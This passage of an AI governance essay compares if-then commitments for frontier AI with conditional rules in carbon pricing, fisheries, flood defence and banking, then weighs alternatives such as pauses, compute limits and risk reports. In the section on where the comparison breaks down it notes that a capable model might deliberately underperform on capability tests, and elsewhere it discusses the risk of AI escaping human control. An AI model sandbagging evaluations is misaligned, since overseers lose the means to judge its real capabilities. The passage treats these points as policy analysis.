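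The government needed a target path for emissions, but it did not have to forecast what levy would achieve it. If the levy was too low, emissions would miss the next target and the levy would go up again. It rose to 60 francs in 2014, 84 in 2016, 96 in 2018 and 120 in 2022.

The levy's last rise was a good test of the rule. Swissinfo reported that emissions in 2020 were 31% below their 1990 level, short of the 33% target. Swiss voters rejected a new climate law in a referendum in June 2021, but Enerdata notes that the levy still went up the following January because the existing rules required it. A commitment can therefore survive a loss of political support for stronger action, at least when the next step is small. The rise of 24 francs a tonne added only about 6 centimes to the price of a litre of heating oil, and the government returns about two-thirds of the revenue to residents and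 businesses.

The rule worked as written, but emissions kept exceeding their targets. The levy is still 120 francs, according to the Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 levy*, and the 2011 law does not allow it to rise further, however far emissions exceed a target.

The levy also responds slowly, since emissions in 2020 determined the price in 2022. A two-year delay does little harm because carbon dioxide builds up over decades. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, by contrast, the estimated cost of the response grew almost a hundredfold in four months.

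### Catch limits for southern bluefin tuna

The southern bluefin tuna fishery is the closest parallel to the argument for if-then commitments, because the countries that fish it adopted a rule after failing to agree on a forecast. They set a shared catch limit through the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT). For almost a decade they struggled to agree on that limit because estimates of the stock were so uncertain, according to *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010).

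In 2002 the commission began to look for a formula that would set the limit from new data, and it adopted one nine years later. According to CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure*, the breeding stock was by then between 3% and 7% of its original size. The members could now accept a rule without settling where in that range the stock was. They aimed to rebuild it to 20% of its original size by 2035.

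Scientists tested the candidate formulas by simulation before the members chose one. CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* describes tests against a range of uncertainties about the fish and the fishery. The method works like this:

1. Scientists build many computer models of the stock, each with different assumptions about matters such as how fast the fish reproduce.
2. In each model, they generate the kind of imperfect data that real surveys would produce.
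3. They apply a candidate formula to those data, set the catch it gives, and calculate what happens to the simulated fish.
4. They repeat this for many simulated years, then compare how well each formula does across all the models.

A small example shows why this can replace a single forecast. Suppose a stock of 100 tonnes of fish grows by either 5% or 15% a year after fishing, and nobody knows which. A manager who assumes 10% could allow a fixed catch of 9 tonnes a year, which would keep the stock steady if growth were 10%. But if growth is 5%, the fish will be gone within 16 years.

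Now suppose the manager starts at 9 tonnes but cuts the catch by 20% after any year in which the stock shrinks, and raises it by 5% after any year in which it grows. If growth is 5%, the stock falls to about 91 tonnes in four years and then begins to recover. If growth is 15%, both the stock and the catch increase. The rule works acceptably well at both growth rates, so the manager can use it without knowing the growth rate.

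The rule still depends on which possibilities the manager has tested. If the stock would shrink by 5% a year even without fishing, no catch limit could save it. The manager therefore has to judge which forecasts are plausible enough to include in the simulation, rather than rely on a single forecast. The commission's models include plausible amounts of illegal fishing, for example, so its formula does not depend on everyone obeying the limit.

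The commission used its first formula, the Bali Procedure, to guide catch limits from 2012 to 2020. Catches rose from a low of 9,459 tonnes in 2011 to about 17,300 tonnes, according to World Tuna Day's *CCSBT convention area* (2026), and an Australian fishery's *Application for reassessment* lists the stock as no longer overfished. These results are encouraging, but catches had been falling for many years before 2011, and nobody can know what the members would have negotiated without a formula.

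Even a well-tested formula can lose the data it needs. The Bali Procedure relied on an aerial survey of young fish, which ended in 2017, so the commission had to design and test a replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, which it adopted in 2019. According to CCSBT's *Non-Technical Summary of the Cape Town Procedure*, the new formula uses three kinds of evidence: genetic tagging of two-year-old fish, catch rates on Japanese fishing boats, and genetic tests that estimate the breeding stock from how many fish are closely related. The count of two-year-olds can reveal a poor generation years before those fish would breed.

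### Flood defences on the Thames

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, protects London from high tides. Rising seas will eventually make it inadequate, but nobody knows exactly when. In 2012, the British government's Environment Agency and its partners published a plan, Thames Estuary 2100, that sets out several possible series of improvements, or "pathways", and a way to switch between them as evidence arrives.

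The planners worked backwards from each danger. An early planning paper, *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, marks a decision point for each major improvement that leaves just enough time to build it before it is needed. One of the limits in the paper is 70 barrier closures a year. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that if the barrier closes too often, engineers can't maintain it properly and it becomes less reliable.

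This is the same subtraction as in the trigger formula, with sea level in place of capability. It requires a forecast of how fast the sea will rise and an estimate of how long construction will take. The plan states the resulting dates and revises them at regular reviews.

| Step | Date in the 2012 plan | Date in the revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
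| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to replace or improve the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the new arrangement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The planners kept the 2070 date because the sea was rising at about the rate they had expected, according to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). They brought the upstream work forward because the rising sea was making the barrier close more often. They also moved the decision about the barrier to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains. In effect, they raised their estimate of the lead time from 20 years to 30.

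Even that may be too short. A critic quoted in *Before the flood*, a press article reposted on e-mc2.gr, points out that the present barrier was not finished until 31 years after the 1953 flood showed the need for one. The planners were about right on how fast the sea would rise, but they seem to have underestimated how long it would take them to respond.

### Comparing the six rules

| Rule | Was the quantity measurable? | Did it lag the danger? | Was lead time built in? | Who could change the rule? | Did it fire as written? |
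|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment thresholds | Yes | No, it gave its signal early | Partly, through inflation forecasts | The central banks | No, both banks replaced them first |
| Bank capital | Yes | Yes | No | Congress, and regulators for most of the ratios | In most failures, but too late to prevent losses |
| Pandemic insurance | Partly, through reported cases and deaths | Yes | No | Nobody alone, while the contract lasted | Yes, but late |
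| Swiss levy | Yes | Yes, by about two years | No | Government, parliament and voters | Yes |
| Tuna catches | Only through estimates | Partly, though counts of young fish gave early warning | Yes, in the simulations | The member countries | Yes, it guided limits from 2012 to 2020 |
| Thames defences | Yes | No | Yes | The Environment Agency | Main decision not yet due |

The Swiss levy and the tuna formula have the best records of being used as written. Both adjust one number at regular intervals, usually by a modest amount, and can correct an earlier mistake at the next adjustment. Neither requires anyone to make a large sacrifice on the day the condition is met. The Thames plan also looks sound so far, mainly because planners have kept checking their estimate of the lead time, but no one will know for decades whether they acted early enough.

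Carrying out a rule did not guarantee protection. American supervisors usually applied the capital rule, and the World Bank's insurance paid in full, but both responses came late because the quantities that triggered them changed only after the damage was well under way. In these cases the timing of the signal mattered more than its precision. Unemployment is much easier to measure than the number of tuna in an ocean, but the tuna formula has worked better.

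The evidence is less clear on whether a rule should be hard to change. The Swiss levy rose in 2022 partly because the increase needed no new vote. But GAO has criticized capital triggers since the 1990s, and they are still in the law. The Environment Agency could easily revise its plan and used that freedom to act sooner, but a developer could use it to delay, especially if the developer bears the cost of keeping the rule.

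These six cases can't prove any of this, because they are well-documented examples rather than a random sample of conditional rules, and features that might explain success tend to appear together. The Swiss levy has small steps, a public measure and a legal basis, so it is impossible to tell from its record which of the three matters most. Success also means something different in each case. Swiss emissions missed their targets even though the levy worked as designed.

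### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most important difference is that AI developers can't learn from repeated trials. American bank supervisors could study hundreds of failures. The Swiss government has raised its levy four times, and the tuna commission can compare its formula with new data every year. A developer passes each dangerous threshold once, and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes showing which test results came before them.

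The pandemic insurance is the closest of the six to an AI commitment in this respect. It covered rare events that grow quickly, and it ran for only three years. Its designers had state-of-the-art models and data on earlier outbreaks, but still chose conditions that proved too slow to trigger. AI developers have even less history to work from.

Unlike fish and tides, AI models could also respond to the tests. A capable model might deliberately underperform, and a company might train its models on tasks that resemble the tests. Banking has a partly similar problem because banks supply much of the data that supervisors use, but supervisors can also inspect the banks' books.

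Most of these rules also bind all the parties whose actions affect the outcome. American banks all face the same law, and the countries in the tuna commission share one limit. An AI company that makes a voluntary commitment binds only itself. It is more like a single fishing nation that promises to stop fishing while the others continue, which might do little to protect the fish stock.

Developers could still borrow the method of testing a rule against many possible futures. They could simulate possible triggers under different growth rates, test errors, lead times and behaviour by rivals, and choose one that works acceptably in all of them. In the worked model, for example, a trigger of 176 on the capabilities index, combined with a pause, is early enough at every rate in METR's estimate for Anthropic, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Ada and Ben could both accept that trigger without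 agreeing on the rate, though Ben might object to stopping earlier than he thinks necessary.

The same method would help much less with setting the threshold. The tuna commission could base its models on catch records going back to 1952 and on decades of research into how fish breed and die. An AI developer has a few years of data on how fast capabilities grow and almost none on how much harm a given capability would cause. It could simulate many assumptions about that harm, but it would have little evidence for ruling any of them out.

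## Rules that need different forecasts

A developer can test a trigger against many growth rates, but still needs forecasts of harm. Other rules avoid some of the forecasts that an if-then commitment needs, but they usually depend more on other forecasts.

### Requiring proof of safety first

Under most if-then commitments, a developer may continue until tests show danger. A government could instead forbid training or releasing a model until the developer has shown that it is safe. The difference matters most when the developer cannot show whether the risk is low or high, because a rule that requires proof of safety would then make the developer stop.

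Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required "an affirmative case" that each model was far enough below the thresholds. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that any leading developer whose models reach a threshold make a "strong argument" that those models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It accepts that developers will disagree about what counts as a good argument, so it wants outsiders to judge the arguments.

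Under a treaty proposed in 2024, countries would halt potentially unsafe training once public AI safety institutes judged that AI was too close to escaping human control. A developer could still build a general-purpose system if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a set level, such as 0.002% (1 in 50,000) a year, a limit borrowed from nuclear reactors. Developers have no method that could establish such a small risk for a new kind of AI model.

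Ada and Ben would find such a rule easier to apply to an ambiguous result. Suppose their company must show that the chance of a new model having X is below 1%. After the ambiguous test described earlier, Ada put the chance at 94% and Ben at 24%. Both figures are far above 1%, so Ada and Ben would agree that the company had not met the requirement.

Ben and Ada would disagree about how strong the evidence that the model lacks X has to be. Before the test, Ben put the chance that it has X at 3% and Ada put it at 60%. To bring Ben's estimate below 1%, a result has to be about three times as likely if the model lacks X as if it has X, while bringing Ada's below 1% takes a result about 150 times as likely.

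If X is near, the rule protects the public but causes a delay. If X is far away, the rule should be a small burden at first, because a developer can argue that its models are too weak to be dangerous. But Anthropic can no longer make that argument easily in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. A developer could therefore face a long delay over a danger that is still distant. If the rule applies before training, the developer also has to forecast what the trained model will be able to do.

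### Stopping now

The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, says a pause "works under a wide variety of scenarios", including faster progress than expected. On this view, the risk has been too high for at least two years, and a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile. People who follow forecasts closely may abandon good projects that would produce results in 2029 to look for quicker ones that turn out worse.

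Stopping now doesn't require forecasting a date, but it does require judging that the danger justifies the cost. Suppose a halt lasting until the safeguards work would cost $500 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if X would otherwise arrive within three years. A director should vote for it only if the chance of X arriving in that time is above 50%, so Ada votes yes and Ben votes no. If the harm would be $100 billion, about what Righetti estimated for one year of his biological scenario, the minimum chance falls to 0.5% and both vote yes. The case for a pause therefore holds across different timelines only for people who think the harm would be very large compared with the cost.

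They also have to forecast how long the pause will last. If researchers need more capable models to learn how to align them, an indefinite pause could last for decades. That might be worth it if X was a year away, but someone who expected X in 2060 would give up decades of benefits for protection that nobody needed yet.

Oliver Habryka, one of the critics of Anthropic's policy, used a date forecast to reach a similar position. He said in 2026 that he would ideally have halted progress at roughly the capability level he expected in early 2027. Two years earlier, he would have thought that level was more than three years away. Since countries were nowhere near agreeing on a global pause within a year, he concluded that they should stop as soon as possible. His reasoning resembles the trigger formula, with the time needed to reach an agreement as the lead time. If he had expected that level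 in 2040, his forecast would have left countries more than a decade to negotiate.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, argued in *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a very good policy would lead to a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely difficult. He thought such a pause would be "much more feasible" once people had significant evidence of dangerous capabilities, though he wasn't sure it would be feasible even then. His plan depends on that evidence arriving before a catastrophe.

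### Which rules governments have accepted

Habryka also thinks advocates of if-then commitments misjudged politics. He argues that governments have shown "substantially less" appetite for conditional rules than for direct ones. His examples of direct rules are the liability for harm in California's SB 1047, proposals in the US Congress to halt data centre construction, and the EU AI Act, whose duties apply whether or not a model has shown a dangerous capability. He has not heard a plausible proposal for making a law depend on a capability test. He thinks people who worked on tests and company policies should have spent more time explaining the danger directly to policymakers.

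Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no appetite for slowing AI down immediately or for limiting the size of training runs, as opposed to requiring companies to report large ones. By contrast, he thought SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice had "significant elements" that resembled the companies' policies. He agreed that political support had fallen well short of his hopes, but considered this an even bigger setback for people who wanted to pause immediately. He also objected that Habryka was comparing direct regulation of any kind with one specific policy.

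The laws that have passed mostly support Karnofsky's position. SB 53 requires the kind of framework that companies were already publishing voluntarily. Companies that follow the EU Code must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and stay below that level. In return, regulators presume that these companies comply with the relevant parts of the AI Act, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains.

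Habryka's examples are weaker. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the plans to halt data centres were only proposals. Habryka himself thinks much of their support came from confused worries about the environment. SB 1047 could also count for either side, since Transformer describes it as a law that would have forced companies to write and follow if-then commitments.

But Habryka is right that governments have not adopted the most demanding part of the idea. SB 53 and the EU Code leave it to each company to define the capability that would require it to stop. Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under specific conditions.

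### Limits based on computing power or spending

A rule based on computing power doesn't depend on capability tests. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, and a model can't reduce that figure by deliberately underperforming. Habryka calls the computing power used in training one of "the most obvious correlates of risk".

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train it. In a June policy proposal written mainly for the US government, Anthropic (2026) recommended the same threshold, but its proposed duties would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

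A fixed limit applies to more and more models as computing gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code assumed its rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. When the Commission published the Code, these experts cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the limit within a few years. If dangerous capabilities are far away, many developers will have to comply for models that pose little risk.

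If those capabilities are near, the greater problem is that a dangerous model could be trained with less computation than the limit. Anthropic acknowledges that the computation needed to train one may fall over time. If better methods halve it every 4.5 to 14.3 months, as Epoch AI estimates, it could fall by a factor of about 6 to 250 over three years. Whoever sets the limit has to forecast this rate or keep revising the limit. Anthropic proposes reviewing it at least once a year.

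The financial test also requires a forecast of who will build dangerous models. It spares small companies a heavy burden, but it would miss one that built a dangerous model cheaply using methods the leading developers had already worked out.

### Publishing the forecast

A rule can also use a date forecast openly, as the EU Code already does. Signatories must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. According to the European Commission, they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or joint estimates with other developers. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The Code therefore uses timelines alongside if-then rules.

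Companies that signed the Code have discussed how to produce these estimates and whether to combine them into a single view for the industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

However, the measure that requires the estimate doesn't require a developer to act on it. A company that expects to reach the next tier in two years has to describe the safeguards it would need there, but it doesn't have to start building them.

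METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes a sample tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer would need RAND's third level of security before developing such a model, so the developer would have to predict what a model will be able to do before training it. METR offers the tier as an illustration, not a recommendation.

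In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Haydn Belfield (2025) suggests that before each major training run, companies disclose the model's expected capability, whether they expect it to approach a risk threshold, how much computation training will use, and when it will start and end. Safety institutes could then have testers ready, and governments could prepare their police and cybersecurity agencies. With more warning, governments might also be less likely to overreact.

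Outsiders could check a prediction by comparing it with the length of the training run and the amounts of computation and data used. If the figures were inconsistent, they could ask why. Belfield accepts that surprises will still happen, so developers would need to keep monitoring the model during training. The check also works less well when progress comes from reinforcement learning, as it did between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3.

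Publishing predictions could reveal a company's release dates and spending to competitors, so Belfield proposes sharing the most sensitive details only with governments.

A company could also use a published forecast to decide when to start preparing. Suppose Ada and Ben's company can spend $60 million on early preparation, which is wasted only if X never arrives. If X arrives and the company hasn't prepared, the delay costs $240 million. Preparing early is worthwhile if X has more than a 20% chance of arriving. Ada would start and Ben would not, but they could agree beforehand to act on the average of their forecasts. That average is 31.5%, so the company would start. Ben would expect this to lose the company about $51 million, so he would need a reason to accept the procedure, such as evidence that the average had been more accurate than his own forecasts.

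Forecasting a capability too early wastes money on preparation, while forecasting it too late leaves the company unprepared. The experts who thought AI would not match the best virologists until after 2030 were off by about five years, so a company should start preparing while the probability is still fairly low instead of waiting until the median forecast date approaches.

A company may also publish a late date to avoid pressure, so somebody has to be able to challenge it. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter complained that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical experience.

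### Goals and reports instead of promises

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, after deciding that it couldn't build the most demanding safeguards alone.

Anthropic's roadmap sets goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable. The company calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and publishes its own assessment of whether it has met them. The goals include trying unconventional security research, logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems, and making its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty programmes.

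In each Risk Report, Anthropic assesses the danger that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because competitors would pose that risk anyway, it must say what it knows about their models and safeguards. If the argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision, its board must approve the report.

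Karnofsky found that achievable goals motivate staff best. He also expects staff to be more honest about danger when their conclusion doesn't force the company to pause.

A company can set achievable goals without forecasting when a dangerous capability will arrive, but it has to forecast how quickly it can build safeguards. This is an easy way to make steady progress if the danger is distant, but if it is near, the company can meet every goal and still be unprepared. For example, if the safeguards take 18 months to build and a model gains the dangerous capability in 12, the company will be exposed for six months even if it finishes the safeguards on schedule.

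The reports protect the public only if readers act on them. GovAI doubts that reporting an unacceptable risk would cause the same reaction as breaking a promise to pause. It adds that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. Karnofsky acknowledges that the policy doesn't require either document to be good, though he thinks the first ones were.

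### Waiting for harm

In 2024, many academics, executives and politicians called for "evidence-based" AI policy. According to Transformer, they wanted policies grounded in "scientific understanding", and many doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. Some implied that governments should not regulate such risks until they knew more.

Transformer objected that "ideally we will never have evidence of such catastrophes happening in the wild". Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, also said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Transformer recommended if-then commitments because under them a dangerous capability is sufficient evidence. Some supporters of evidence-based policy had similarly proposed matching possible responses to particular capabilities or demonstrated harms. An if-then rule can therefore also have actual harm, such as an injury or an attack,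 as its trigger.

If dangerous capabilities are far away, having no rule is cheaper. If they are near, the result of having no rule depends on whether small accidents happen before large ones. Suppose models with such a capability cause an average of one limited accident a year and one catastrophe every 50 years, and a government takes two years after the first limited accident to put safeguards in place. The chance of a catastrophe before the safeguards are in place is about 6%. If limited accidents happen on average once every ten years instead, the chance rises to about 20%.

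People who want to wait therefore have to forecast that the first serious harm will be survivable, and that someone will recognise AI as its cause. That forecast is reasonable for chatbots that give bad medical advice, because the harm builds up over many cases. It is much less reasonable for an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions the first time.

Governments that plan to respond to harm also have to forecast how long the response will take. In its June proposal, Anthropic notes that surveillance systems, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis". These governments still have to pay for some of their defences beforehand.

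### Combining the rules

The table compares these rules with an if-then commitment that includes a pause the developer will really carry out.

| Rule | Date forecast | Rate forecast | Lead time | Conditional risk forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment with a pause | No | For the time between tests | No | To set the threshold |
| Proof of safety first | No, but expectations affect how much proof people want | If the rule applies before training | No | To decide how much risk is acceptable |
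| Stop now | Only if the harm is not very large compared with the cost | No | To know how long the stop will last | To justify the cost |
| Computing or spending limit | No | To keep the limit up to date | No | To set the limit |
| Published forecast | Yes | Yes | To know when to start preparing | To define the risk tiers |
| Goals and reports | To judge whether the goals are enough | For the time between reports | To know which goals are achievable | To assess the remaining risk |
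| Waiting for harm | No | To know how fast the danger grows during the response | To know how long the response will take | To judge whether the first harm will be survivable |

Some of these rules conflict, since nobody can both stop now and wait for harm. Karnofsky thinks a company can't plan around both goals it can achieve and whatever it would take to make the risk very low, because its teams need to know which work to put first.

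Rules based on computing power and rules based on model assessments can work well together. The EU uses computing power to decide which developers must assess their models, and uses the assessments to decide which safeguards the models need. This reduces the burden on developers of harmless models, but the rules still don't cover dangerous models below the computing limit.

Governments could also attach consequences to risk reports. Under one option in Anthropic's June proposal, an agency could prohibit a developer from releasing further models if the developer's own report or an independent review found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would give companies a reason to understate the danger, which is the problem Karnofsky hoped to solve by separating reports from pauses. The proposal therefore relies on independent evaluators with access to the unredacted reports and the most capable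 models.

The most useful combination may be early preparation based on a forecast and a hard stop based on tests. Suppose the company in the worked model stops when tests show a score of 184, which is early enough even if growth doubles. It starts building safeguards when it expects to reach that score in 18 months. If the score rises 14 points a year, the company starts at 163 and the safeguards are ready in time.

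If growth then doubles, its models reach 184 after nine months, and the company stops for about nine months instead of 18. If growth halves, the safeguards are ready 18 months early, and the company has paid for them sooner than necessary. Ada and Ben would still have to choose a forecast for the preparation stage. But an error in that forecast would delay the company or cost it money rather than expose the public to risk, as long as the company actually stopped at 184.
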